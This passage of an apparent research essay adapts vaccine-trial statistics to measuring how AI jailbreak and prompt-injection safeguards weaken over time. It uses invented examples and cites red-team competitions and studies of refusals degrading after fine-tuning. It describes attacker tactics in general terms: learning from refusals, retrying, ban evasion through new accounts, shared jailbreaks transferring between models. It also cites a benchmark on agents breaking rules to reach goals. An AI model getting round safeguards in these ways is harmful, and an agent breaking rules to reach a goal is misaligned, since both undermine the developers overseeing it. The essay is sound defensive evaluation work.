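The limits on the later challenge effect assume that if everyone had waited, each arm would have had at least as many month 2 successes as it had in the real trial. Janvin and Stensrud consider this assumption safe for vaccines. People exposed to a virus without falling ill may gain some immunity, so those who waited should be, if anything, easier to infect. They cite a possible example in RSV, a respiratory virus whose infections rose after COVID-19 lockdowns had kept people away from it.

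An attacker may work out from a refusal roughly what the safeguard reacts to. Attackers who have tried and failed are then more likely to succeed next time than attackers who have not yet tried.

Example D shows how this affects the figures. It changes one thing in Example B, and its numbers are also invented. In month 1 of Example B, 1,500 of the 3,000 attackers who can beat only the old safeguard try the patch and fail. In Example D, all 1,500 have worked out how to beat the patch by month 2, while attackers who have not yet tried learn nothing. Half of the 1,500 try again, which adds 750 successes to the 250 in Example B.

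| | Example B | Example D |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 successes, comparison arm | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Month 1 successes, patched arm | 500 | 500 |
| Month 2 successes, comparison arm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Month 2 successes, patched arm | 250 | 1,000 |
| Month 2 efficacy implied by the incidence ratio | 75% | 0% |
| R (95% confidence interval) | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) | 0.25 (0.22 to 0.29) |
| Limits on the later challenge effect | 25% to 92% | –50% to 67% |
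| True later challenge effect | 75% | 75% |

The true challenge effect stays at 75% because it describes attackers who waited, and the patch works as well against them as before. The upper limit is now 67%, so the limits exclude the true value. The constant-effect test rejects, and so does the weaker test that allows attempts to vary in strength. Adjusting the upper limit for the share of attackers who try again lowers it to 50%, even further from the true value. A larger trial would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

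The error is usually in this direction even if attackers learn in both arms, because a better safeguard produces more failures to learn from. In month 1 of Example B, 4,500 attackers fail against the patch and 3,000 against the old safeguard. Suppose a tenth of each group learns to beat the safeguard it faced, and half of those who learn try again. Month 2 then has 475 successes in the patched arm and 1,150 in the comparison arm. The incidence ratio implies an efficacy of 59%, and the test rejects again.

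The developer can use its logs to tell whether attackers are learning from their own failures or from each other. In Example C, where newcomers also knew about the patch's weaknesses, people making their first attempt in month 2 did better than those who made theirs in month 1. In Example D, first-time attackers did no better in month 2 than in month 1.

| Share of attackers who succeed, patched arm | Example C | Example D |
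|---|---|---|
| First attempt, made in month 1 | 10% | 10% |
| First attempt, made in month 2 | 20% | 10% |
| Second attempt, made in month 2 | 11% | 33% |

Comparing late starters works here too, as it did in Example C. Late starters produce 250 successes in the patched arm and 1,000 in the comparison arm, which gives the correct 75%. The developer can also correct the upper limit by replacing the patched arm's 1,000 successes in month 2 with the 250 from first attempts, which raises the limit to 92%, as in Example B.

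That correction shouldn't hide the other 750 successes, which are real. The patch in Example D mostly delays attackers, and a developer worried about harm needs to know that. Evaluators should report the efficacy for first attempts alongside the success rate for second attempts.

Testers can measure how much attackers gain by adapting to a defence. *Render Before Reading* (2026) studies a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The defence converts this material into an image before the agent sees it. The study tests three kinds of automated attack: attacks developed and tested on text, the same attacks carried over to images unchanged, and attacks developed directly against images. Comparing the last two shows how much a fixed set of attacks would understate the danger. In another part of the study, seven experts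 were paid about $20,000 for 144 hours of work, and could adjust each attempt after seeing how the model responded to the previous one. A developer could split a similar budget between testers who have practised on the patch and those who have not.

### Persistence that looks like decay

A standard attempt should include the same number of tries on both dates, which is harder to ensure for safeguards than for vaccines. Most people have limited control over how often they meet a virus, but an attacker can send another prompt with almost no effort.

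If each try succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 – (1 – q)ⁿ. The next table uses invented success rates of 5% per try against the old safeguard and 1% per try against the new one.

| Tries per attacker | Beat the old safeguard | Beat the new safeguard | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 57% |
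| 200 | Nearly 100% | 87% | 13% |

Measured efficacy falls as attackers make more tries, because almost all of them have already got past the old safeguard while more keep getting past the new one. If attackers averaged 10 tries in the month of release and 50 six months later, measured efficacy would drop from 76% to 57% with no change in either safeguard. The cause would be visible in the logs, where tries per attacker would have grown fivefold while the success rate per try stayed at 5% for the old safeguard and 1% for the new one.

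The simplest fix is to choose a number of tries before the trial, such as ten, and count only successes within each attacker's first ten. Another is to compare the logarithms of the shares of attackers who have not yet succeeded. After 50 tries, that share is 7.7% against the old safeguard and 60.5% against the new one. The ratio ln(0.605)/ln(0.077) is 0.196, which gives an efficacy of 80%, and the result would be the same after 10 tries or 200. This second method requires attackers of similar skill, because with mixed skill the ratio drifts in the same way as the hazard ratio in Example A.

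The patch's 13% efficacy in the last row is still accurate for an attacker willing to try 200 times. A developer can limit tries, for example by suspending an account after ten blocked requests. That would keep efficacy near 76%, but only if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks were prompt injections, so these rates do not carry over directly to jailbreaks. For every model, successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so repeated attempts kept producing successes even against the most resistant model.

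At those two rates, the relative protection depends heavily on how many attempts each attacker makes. On a single attempt, Opus 4.5 reduces successes by 94% relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, which suggests around 80 attempts per person. If every attempt had the average chance of success and was independent of the others, an attacker making 80 attempts would succeed against Opus 4.5 a third of the time and against Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always, so the reduction would be only 67%.

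The attempts were not independent, because a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Chance also played a part, since many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models and similar for several weaker ones. An attacker who fails with a good method may therefore succeed by trying it again, which the constant-effect test does not account for.

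### Attempts that depend on the arm

The constant-effect test and the limits can both produce wrong results if attackers recognise the new safeguard from its refusals and then give up, try harder or go elsewhere.

In another invented variation on Example B, half of the patched arm's would-be attackers recognise the patch in month 1 and hold off. The patched arm has 250 successes instead of 500, so efficacy appears to be 87.5%. By month 2, word has spread that the patch can be beaten, though not how, and attackers in the patched arm return to the normal rate of attempts. They achieve 375 first successes, compared with 1,000 in the comparison arm, so efficacy appears to be 62.5%. The patch stopped the same kinds of people in both months, and its true efficacy was 75% throughout.

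If the patch had instead provoked more attempts in month 1, efficacy would have looked too low early on and seemed to improve later. Either bias shows up as an unequal number of attempts in the two arms. Here, 2,500 attackers try in the patched arm in month 1 and 5,000 try in the comparison arm.

Dividing successes by the number of attackers making their first attempt corrects the estimate only if the decision to hold off is unrelated to skill. In that case, 10% of first attempts succeed in the patched arm and 40% in the comparison arm in both months, which gives the correct efficacy of 75%. But if all the attackers who give up would have failed against the patch anyway, the patched arm still has its 500 successes in month 1, now from only 2,750 attempts. Dividing by attempts then gives an efficacy of 55%, while dividing by everyone randomised gives 75%.

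Requests that the patch does not cover can help show whether able attackers are holding off or only hopeless ones have given up. The calculation that Ashby and colleagues use to correct for differences in risk can also correct for differences in activity. If able attackers are holding off, the patched arm will have half as many successes on uncovered requests in month 1 as the other arm. Dividing the ratio for covered requests, 0.125, by 0.5 gives 0.25, or 75% efficacy. If only hopeless attackers have given up, the two arms will have equal numbers of successes on uncovered requests, and the ratio for covered requests, 0.25, needs no correction.

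A safeguard also works partly by deterring attackers. *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) separates a vaccine's biological effect from the effect of knowing about it. Vaccinated people may meet more people because they feel safe, which would offset some of the protection. The paper describes a trial that separates these effects by randomly assigning both the treatment and a message about which treatment the person received. Because the message is sometimes false, such a trial is ethically difficult for vaccines.

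False messages would pose less danger to paid testers, provided the developer explained afterwards. With 1,000 testers in each of the four groups, invented results might be:

| | Told they face the old safeguard | Told they face the new safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard, successes | 400 | 300 |
| New safeguard, successes | 100 | 75 |

The new safeguard cuts successes by 75%, whichever safeguard the testers believe they face. Believing they face the new one cuts successes by 25%, because some testers give up sooner. Once the developer has released the new safeguard and everyone knows about it, the relevant comparison is between 400 successes and 75, a reduction of 81%. If the deterrent effect later disappears, efficacy falls to 75% even though the safeguard itself works as well as before.

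Stensrud and colleagues also propose a cheaper method for ordinary trials, which is to ask participants which treatment they think they received and then compare those who hold the same belief. They note that if a treatment works noticeably well, participants may guess correctly because of the result. This problem is more serious for safeguards. An attacker whom the patch has just blocked is likely to guess correctly, and the attackers it blocks are on average less skilled than those it doesn't. Comparing attackers with the same belief would then mix the effect of the patch with differences in skill. A developer could avoid this by asking testers before their first attempt, although most would have little evidence on which to base a guess.

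The arm is easier to conceal at the start. The competition gave the models random names that differed for each participant, so that nobody could choose a target by reputation. Participants could still switch between models whenever they liked, and they divided their effort unevenly among them.

Even a simple success rate can hide how many people gave up. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges and 217 active players. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last. The others may have tried the last task and failed, or they may have stopped before reaching it, and only failed attempts would be evidence that the final defence works. Similarly, attackers who switch to another company's model improve the patched arm's figures, but the harm may still happen elsewhere.

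### When the people who fail are the ones who leave

Selection among attackers can also have the opposite effect to depletion. People who fail may lose interest, while those who succeed have good reason to continue. If an analyst counts every success by active accounts, rather than only each account's first, the group being measured becomes more skilled over time.

The next table uses the attacker types from Example B, but here every active attacker makes an attempt each month, those who succeed continue, and half of those who fail leave.

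| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active attackers, comparison arm | 10,000 | 7,000 | 5,500 |
| Active attackers, patched arm | 10,000 | 5,500 | 3,250 |
| Successful attackers, comparison arm | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Successful attackers, patched arm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate, comparison arm | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| Success rate, patched arm | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| Efficacy among active attackers | 75% | 68% | 58% |

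Efficacy among active attackers falls towards zero, because eventually only successful attackers remain in either arm. The patch causes this decline by making more attackers fail, so more of them leave the patched arm and the success rate there rises proportionally faster. An analyst can recognise the pattern because success rates rise in both arms, whereas under ordinary depletion they fall. The fix is to keep the attackers who left in the denominator. Dividing by all 10,000 attackers originally randomised gives an efficacy of 75% every month.

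Successful attackers may also come back under new accounts, especially if the developer bans the old ones. Suppose that everyone who succeeds in month 1 of Example B opens a new account, and the developer randomises these accounts as if they belonged to new users. Of the 2,500 returning attackers, 1,000 can beat both safeguards and 1,500 can beat only the old one. If they are split evenly between the arms, 500 of the 1,250 in the patched arm can succeed, and all 1,250 in the comparison arm can. Efficacy among the new accounts is 60%, compared with 75% among the original accounts.

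The two groups differ because past success is a form of selection. An attacker who could beat both safeguards could have succeeded in either arm in month 1, while one who could beat only the old safeguard could have succeeded only in the comparison arm. A sudden drop in efficacy among newly opened accounts, but not among accounts from the start of the trial, suggests that attackers are returning. Returning attackers also spoil the comparison of first attempts that fixed Example D, because their new accounts look like late starters.

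The developer can limit the damage by enrolling accounts only at the start, linking accounts that appear to belong to one person, and giving any new account the same safeguard as the one it replaces. Linking will miss some of the more careful attackers, who may also be more skilled.

A small group of attackers seems to persist much longer than the rest. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared jailbreak prompts online between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, producing nine each on average. The records show who published jailbreaks but not who succeeded or failed, and one person may have used several accounts. But if persistence is this uneven among people who attack a live system, the mix of attackers could change considerably within a few months as some of them leave.

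### One jailbreak, many successes

Vaccine trials can reasonably treat participants as independent when a few thousand volunteers live among millions of other people and rarely infect each other. But hundreds of attackers may copy a jailbreak that one of them found, so successes can greatly outnumber discoveries.

Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ, between members of the same group. If each group has m members, n observations carry about as much information as

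n / (1 + (m – 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 50 users per shared jailbreak and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. A trial with 700 successes then has the information of about 45.

This can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the comparison arm has 225 successes in each of two months, while the patched arm has 100 and then 150, for a total of 700. R is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.91, and the test rejects a constant effect (p-value about 0.01). Multiplying the variance by 15.7 widens the interval to 0.19–2.3 and raises the p-value to about 0.5. One or two jailbreaks that happened to become popular in the second month could easily explain the apparent loss of protection.

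The divisor is an approximation. It assumes that groups are equal in size and that all members of a group are in the same arm and month. A few very large groups would leave even less information. If a shared jailbreak works against both safeguards, its popularity raises successes in both arms, so part of the effect cancels in the incidence ratio. The correction matters most for jailbreaks that work against only one safeguard.

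To find shared jailbreaks, a developer can look for sudden jumps in successes and for many successes with nearly identical text. Dziemian and colleagues did both. Successes against some models began to rise more steeply partway through the competition. In two cases, this coincided with the discovery of a template that worked widely. The researchers also linked attacks with very similar wording and found five groups that worked across several scenarios. The largest contained 63 successful attacks, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A different person wrote each of the four largest groups, which together contained 98 successful attacks.

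After grouping successes this way, the analyst can bootstrap whole groups instead of individual accounts, so that each resample includes or omits all the successes from a given jailbreak together. The developer should publish the number of distinct jailbreaks alongside the number of successes. If one jailbreak accounts for nearly the whole decline, the trial has in effect observed a single event. It can show that the patch is weaker today, but it provides little evidence about how long the next patch will last.

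Sharing can bias the efficacy estimate as well as widen its margin of error, because discoveries cross between the arms. Suppose someone in Example B finds a jailbreak for the patch that gives the patched arm 500 extra successes in month 2, for a total of 750. If the jailbreak does not work on the old safeguard, the incidence ratio is 750/1,000 and efficacy is 25%. If it does, and the comparison arm also gains 500 successes, the ratio is 750/1,500 and efficacy is 50%. The patched arm has the same number of successes in both cases, so reporting efficacy alone in the second case would hide half the loss.

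How often an attack transfers to another model seems to depend on which model it first beat. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. If safeguards behave like these models, attackers who beat a strong patch will often be able to beat the old safeguard too, but experience with the old safeguard will help them less against the patch. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, also found that attacks transferred well between models and warned that different systems could fail together.

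*APort Vault* (2026) found much less transfer when it tested whether attackers could make AI agents send unauthorised payments. It ran 2,809 attacks against 14 models at its main difficulty levels, and no attack beat more than five of them. Part of the contrast comes from counting every attack, since most beat no model. Of the 83 that beat at least one model, 40 beat another. Even so, a successful attack beat only about 5% of the other models on average, far below the rates for attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5. A developer can't assume either pattern will hold for two safeguards on the same model, so they should test a sample of jailbreaks from each arm against the other arm's safeguard.

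Once shared, a jailbreak may also need no further work. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the newer model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. When attacks are this easy to copy, the number of successes depends mostly on how many people have seen them.

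### New kinds of attack as new strains

A new kind of attack can lower a safeguard's overall efficacy, just as a new strain of a virus can lower a vaccine's. Perényi and colleagues acknowledge that their test may reject a constant effect when several strains are circulating.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by calculating efficacy separately for each strain. They divide the risk of infection with that strain in the vaccine arm by the same risk in the placebo arm, then subtract the result from one. *Variant Specific Treatment Effects with Applications in Vaccine Studies* (Perényi and Stensrud, 2025) places such estimates within a formal framework for causal inference. Epidemiologists call a difference in efficacy between strains a sieve effect, because the vaccine holds back some strains and lets others through.

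A developer can do the same for each kind of attack. In the next invented trial, each arm is so large that depletion hardly matters. The patch stops 80% of otherwise successful attacks of an established kind and 20% of those of a new kind.

| First successes | Comparison arm, month 1 | Patched arm, month 1 | Comparison arm, month 2 | Patched arm, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established kind | 900 | 180 | 400 | 80 |
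| New kind | 100 | 80 | 600 | 480 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 1,000 | 560 |

Overall efficacy drops from 74% to 44%, but efficacy against each kind of attack stays the same. Overall efficacy is an average of the efficacies against the two kinds, weighted by each kind's share of the comparison arm's successes, and the new kind's share has risen from 10% to 60%. The constant-effect test gives R = 0.46 for all successes together and exactly 1 for each kind separately. From the separate results, the developer would learn that the patch has not lost strength and that the new attacks require a second patch.

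Attackers can still distort the separate figures, because an attacker whom the patch stops may well try a different kind of attack, whereas a person protected against one strain doesn't seek out another. In month 1, the patch stops 720 attackers who would have succeeded with the established kind. If 90 of them switch to the new kind and succeed, the patched arm has 170 successes of that kind and the comparison arm has 100. Efficacy against the new kind is then minus 70%, as if the patch had made the model more vulnerable to it, when the patch has only changed which attack people use.

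A negative figure for one kind of attack alongside a high figure for another suggests that attackers switched, but a patch that opened a new weakness would produce the same pattern. To tell which happened, the developer can hire testers and assign each one both a safeguard and a kind of attack. The testers can't switch, so any remaining harm must come from the patch. To judge the patch as a whole, the developer should use the overall figure of 65%, which correctly counts the 90 attackers as successes.

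Comparisons between kinds of attack can stay accurate when the separate efficacy figures are wrong. Suppose nobody switches, but attackers recognise the patch and make half as many attempts of both kinds in month 1. The patched arm then has 90 successes of the established kind and 40 of the new kind, so efficacy appears to be 90% and 60%. Both figures are too high. But the patch appears to let through 10% of the established kind and 40% of the new kind, and this fourfold ratio is the same as before. The developer can rely on the ratio as long as recognising the patch discourages both kinds of attack equally.

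The developer must decide how to classify attacks before seeing which arm each success came from. If an analyst picks out the jailbreaks that beat the patch and labels them a new kind, the labeling itself will make the patch seem weak against that kind and strong against everything else. The blinded grader who scores the outputs can also apply the labels, using definitions written at the start. Any attack that fits no definition should go into a separate category. If that category grows from month to month, attackers have probably found something new.

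## How model and safeguard updates break the assumptions

In a vaccine trial, everyone in the vaccine arm gets the same product. But an AI developer may retrain a classifier, rewrite the model's standing instructions or replace the model while a trial is running. Attackers' success rate in the patched arm can then change even if they have learned nothing.

### One name, several treatments

The analyses so far assume consistency, which means that the result the developer observes for an attacker in arm a is the result that attacker would have under safeguard a. In symbols, Y = Y(a) whenever A = a, where A is the attacker's arm and Y is the observed result. Y(a) has a definite value only if safeguard a has a single version or all its versions would give the same result. Janvin and Stensrud worry mainly about differences in exposure, because some people encounter far more virus than others,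 but in a safeguard trial the treatment can differ too.

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 while keeping the model's name. By August 2026, it had rewritten the rules behind the model's biology classifier and retrained the classifier. Anthropic can also widen or narrow a classifier's "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution, and it warns that its cybersecurity classifiers may change in response to feedback. According to a company statement that Willison reproduced, blocked biology requests originally went to an older model, Opus 4.8. By August they went to Opus 5. If the grader judges whatever answer the user receives, a new fallback model can change the success rate even when the classifier blocks the same requests.

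One arm can also contain several versions of a safeguard at once. Anthropic says that refining the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals", so two people using the same model may face different safeguards. An average over several versions is meaningful as long as the share of attackers facing each version doesn't change, as with attempts of varying strength.

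Measured efficacy can fall when the share of accounts on each setting changes, even if neither setting becomes easier to beat. Suppose a new safeguard has a strict setting, which 10% of attackers beat, and a looser one for trusted accounts, which 20% beat. The old safeguard lets 40% through. At release every account has the strict setting, so efficacy relative to the old safeguard is 75%. Six months later, 60% of the attackers' accounts have moved to the looser setting. The success rate against the new safeguard is now 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%, or 16%, and efficacy is 60%. Because efficacy falls as accounts age, an analyst could easily mistake the drop for attackers learning from experience.

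Comparing trusted accounts only with other trusted accounts would help if accounts in both arms earn trust in the same way. They won't if each block by the new safeguard lowers an account's trust score. The developer should therefore base the scores on signals that the new safeguard doesn't affect.

### When the comparison arm improves

Some vaccine analyses also assume that people on placebo have the same average risk whether exposure comes early or after a period of isolation. In the notation of the four-arm trial, Janvin and Stensrud write this as

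P₁(a = 0, e₁ = 1) = P₂(a = 0, e₁ = 0, e₂ = 1).

This assumption could fail if people lost natural immunity while isolated. Janvin and Stensrud think that unlikely in the COVID-19 trial, because about 95% of participants had never had the disease.

The assumption is much less safe for AI. Both arms of a safeguard trial usually run on the same underlying model, so an update to that model affects the comparison arm too. Here is an invented example with 1,000 new testers in each arm on each date, and a model update in between:

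| | At release | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Successes against the old safeguard | 400 | 200 |
| Successes against the new safeguard | 100 | 100 |
| Efficacy | 75% | 50% |
| Successes the new safeguard prevents | 300 | 100 |

The new safeguard lets through 10% of testers on both dates. Efficacy falls only because the updated model now refuses many requests that the old safeguard missed and the new one already caught. An analyst who assumed the comparison arm was unchanged would divide 1 – 0.75 by 1 – 0.50, get 0.5, and conclude that the success rate in the patched arm had doubled.

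The lower efficacy still correctly measures what the patch adds to the updated model. But no new jailbreak caused the decline, so searching for one would waste time.

How much an update changes efficacy depends on how much its effect overlaps with the patch's. If the update had stopped half of the successful testers in each arm, leaving 200 and 50 later successes, efficacy would have stayed at 75%. The developer could avoid the problem by freezing the comparison arm's model as well as its safeguard, but the trial would then measure the combined effect of the patch and the update. A better check is to have some testers attack a stored copy of the original comparison system. If 40% still beat the copy and only 20% beat the live version, the update caused the drop.

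Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks uses a baseline that changes with what other tools can do. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak is rated severe if no other tool can find the flaw. Today it gets the lowest rating because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

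### Whether updates weaken refusals

Updates can also make a model easier to misuse, even when nobody means to change its safety. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight open chat models further on ordinary, harmless data. They produced 138 new versions and gave each one 288 harmful requests without any jailbreak. In 84 versions, the share of these requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

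The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the type of data. In the main experiment, which used a light form of fine-tuning on seven of the models, three collections of general instructions and answers raised compliance by medians of 22, 22 and 15 points. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect, although maths raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Cao and colleagues also ran each combination of model and data three times with different random seeds, and compliance differed between runs by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A developer therefore can't test one version of a model and assume that another trained the same way is equally safe.

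Other work suggests that even small updates can weaken safety, and that the type of training data doesn't reliably predict whether they will. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the damage sometimes levelled off after as few as 100 training examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on maths problems substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the same model kept refusing after maths training in Cao and colleagues' experiment. Different training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement.

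Cao and colleagues' results also suggest that a model update could weaken a safeguard even if the safeguard itself is unchanged. They trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the new versions. Probes that read a model's internal activity at the end of the user's request still worked, missing at most 3% of harmful requests. Probes that read the activity just before the answer began missed a median of 39% in the versions whose refusals had weakened. Cao and colleagues built the probes to study the models rather than to protect them, but a developer that uses probes as safeguards should retest them after every model update.

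All of these experiments used only harmless or task-specific data, but a developer's own update would normally include safety training. Comparisons of successive releases are closer to what happens in a live trial, and their results are mixed.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families with the same 726 hostile prompts. Human raters judged that attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models, less often on the newer Pixtral model, and about as often on the newer Qwen model. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. The size of the changes is uncertain, because the paper reports an overall rise of 8% for GPT but also gives success rates that go from about 5% to 27%. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12. If the second group was stricter, that would probably have raised the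 success rates for every family, so it wouldn't explain why Pixtral's fell.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to develop new attacks for each generation of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Each model had only three runs, so these figures show at most the direction of change. Attacks developed for earlier generations succeeded on Gemma 4 no more than 2.8% of the time, far less often than those developed for Gemma 4 itself.

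Smaller version changes can also make a model either safer or riskier. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested a different risk, that a model will carry out a harmless task, such as translation, on harmful text that a user supplies. By that measure, GPT-3.5 became safer between its June and November 2023 versions, then lost part of that gain in the January 2024 version, which had resisted many jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' tests.

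*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour fell in five pairs and rose in four. The scenarios tested whether agents break rules to reach a goal, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Still, a developer has no good reason to assume that an update will leave the comparison arm's results unchanged, or that it will shift them in a particular direction.

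### When recorded successes trigger new patches

Some updates happen because of the trial. A developer who sees attackers using a jailbreak will want to block it, so the safeguard in month 2 depends on who succeeded in month 1.

This feedback can favour either arm. More attacks succeed against the weaker arm, so the developer makes more repairs to it and it tends to catch up. Suppose half of the 400 early successes against the old safeguard in the last table came from one shared jailbreak that never worked on the new one. If the developer closes it, the old safeguard lets through 200 attackers instead of 400, and efficacy again falls from 75% to 50%. But if the developer repairs only the new safeguard because the old one is due for retirement, those repairs can hide a real weakness in the original patch.

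Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose defences include such repairs. The developer collects jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, that people post online or that outsiders submit for a reward. It adds them to the training data and updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours, producing about 180 versions over six months.

Updating the system only once a day would make the test unrealistic, because a paid tester who found a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list of test requests in one sitting. A real user might benefit from only a few answers a day before the next update closed the jailbreak. During the evaluation, the developer therefore updates the system after 24 hours or after a tester has obtained a set number of harmful answers, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues set the number at three, assuming that novices would not benefit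 from more than three answers a day. If that assumption is wrong, the developer patches too quickly during the test, and the results overstate the protection.

Testers may also find so few jailbreaks that the developer rarely sees the patching process at work. Clymer and colleagues suggest oversampling these jailbreaks. The developer makes several variations of each one, gives each variation to a different tester, and treats the results as separate "what if" cases. This gives a steadier estimate of how much harmful help attackers get before a patch takes effect. To estimate the overall risk, the developer must still account for how often testers find a jailbreak.

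The variations are also less informative than separate discoveries. Two jailbreaks with ten variations each give 20 cases, but if the correlation between variations of the same jailbreak is 0.5, the earlier formula shows that they are equivalent to only 20/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 3.6, independent cases.

With repairs this frequent, the original patch no longer exists after six months, so nobody can observe how well it would have protected live users by then. The trial can instead measure a patching policy, which is a rule for when and how to change the safeguard. Similarly, when doctors adjust a drug's dose according to each patient's test results, medical researchers compare rules for setting the dose. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair even though the safeguard keeps changing, because the developer commits to the rule before the trial.

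The update rule has to be specific for the consistency assumption to hold. "Retrain every 24 hours on all confirmed jailbreaks" is a treatment another developer could repeat, while "fix problems as they arise" is not. The rule should also specify which reports can prompt a repair. If jailbreaks found in the comparison arm lead to repairs in the patched arm, the patched arm benefits from warnings that would disappear once the trial ended. The same rule may also work differently after full release, when more users report the weaknesses they find.

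A policy's speed can matter as much as its efficacy. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. Because harmful projects take time, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a one-month deadline for repairs was short enough. The simulation used example values, and Clymer and colleagues warn that the model is highly uncertain and that this approach probably wouldn't work for harms that take only a few days to carry out.

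### Running a trial through updates

The developer should start by pinning versions, which means keeping everything that affects the outcome unchanged during each counting interval. This includes the model, its standing instructions, the classifiers and their thresholds, the routing rules and the fallback model. Two weeks may be a realistic interval. If a repair can't wait, the developer should make it and keep counting until the planned end date. Stopping at the burst of successes that prompted the repair would make the success rate look too high.

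Next, the developer should log every change, with the time, the arms and accounts affected, and the reason. Recording the reason helps separate repairs prompted by the trial's own successes, which are part of the patching policy, from routine model updates, which are not. Outside testers can record some changes too. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that programs using Fable 5 would receive a reason whenever it refused a flagged request. Testers who save these reasons can tell which safeguard blocked a request and are less likely to mistake a fallback model's answer for Fable 5's.

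The developer should randomise again at each release to undo the effect of depletion. If the developer in Example A pooled the 17,960 attackers left after month 1 and reassigned them at random, each arm would have about 1,100 skilled attackers among 8,980. Month 2 would then produce about 818 successes against the old safeguard and 409 against the new one, giving the correct efficacy of 50%.

The pool for reassignment should include attackers who have already succeeded, if they are still active. Leaving them out does not change efficacy in Example A, where the patch halves everyone's chances. In Example B, leaving them out would give an efficacy of 82% instead of 75%, because too few of the remaining attackers can beat both safeguards.

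The developer can then tabulate efficacy by version and age. In the next invented example, it releases a new safeguard each month but keeps earlier ones running for randomly chosen accounts. The table shows each safeguard's efficacy relative to a stored copy of the old system, measured with new attackers each month.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard released in January | 75% | 68% | 60% |
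| Safeguard released in February | – | 74% | 66% |
| Safeguard released in March | – | – | 75% |

Each safeguard loses seven or eight percentage points a month. If the developer had moved every account to the newest version, it would have seen only 75%, 74% and 75%, and might have concluded that its safeguards don't weaken.

Such a table can mislead if the developer retires a safeguard as soon as someone breaks it, because the only older versions still in service are those nobody has broken. Suppose a developer has 100 safeguards. Each month, attackers have a 50% chance of breaking each of the 50 weak ones and a 10% chance of breaking each of the 50 strong ones. They break 30% of the safeguards in the first month, 24% of those left in the second and 19% in the third. The rate falls because the weak safeguards are retired sooner, even though no safeguard has improved, just as more susceptible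 people in a vaccine trial leave the at-risk group sooner. To correct for this, the developer can have paid testers keep attacking stored copies of the retired versions.

Finally, the developer should report the effect of monthly replacement separately from the durability of any one patch. If 40% of attackers beat the old system in March, 160 of every 1,000 would beat the January safeguard and 100 would beat the newest one. Monthly replacement would prevent 60 of those 160 successes, or about 38%. The true benefit could be larger, because attackers have less reason to study the January safeguard once most accounts have moved to newer ones, and it might have weakened faster if it had stayed in service everywhere.
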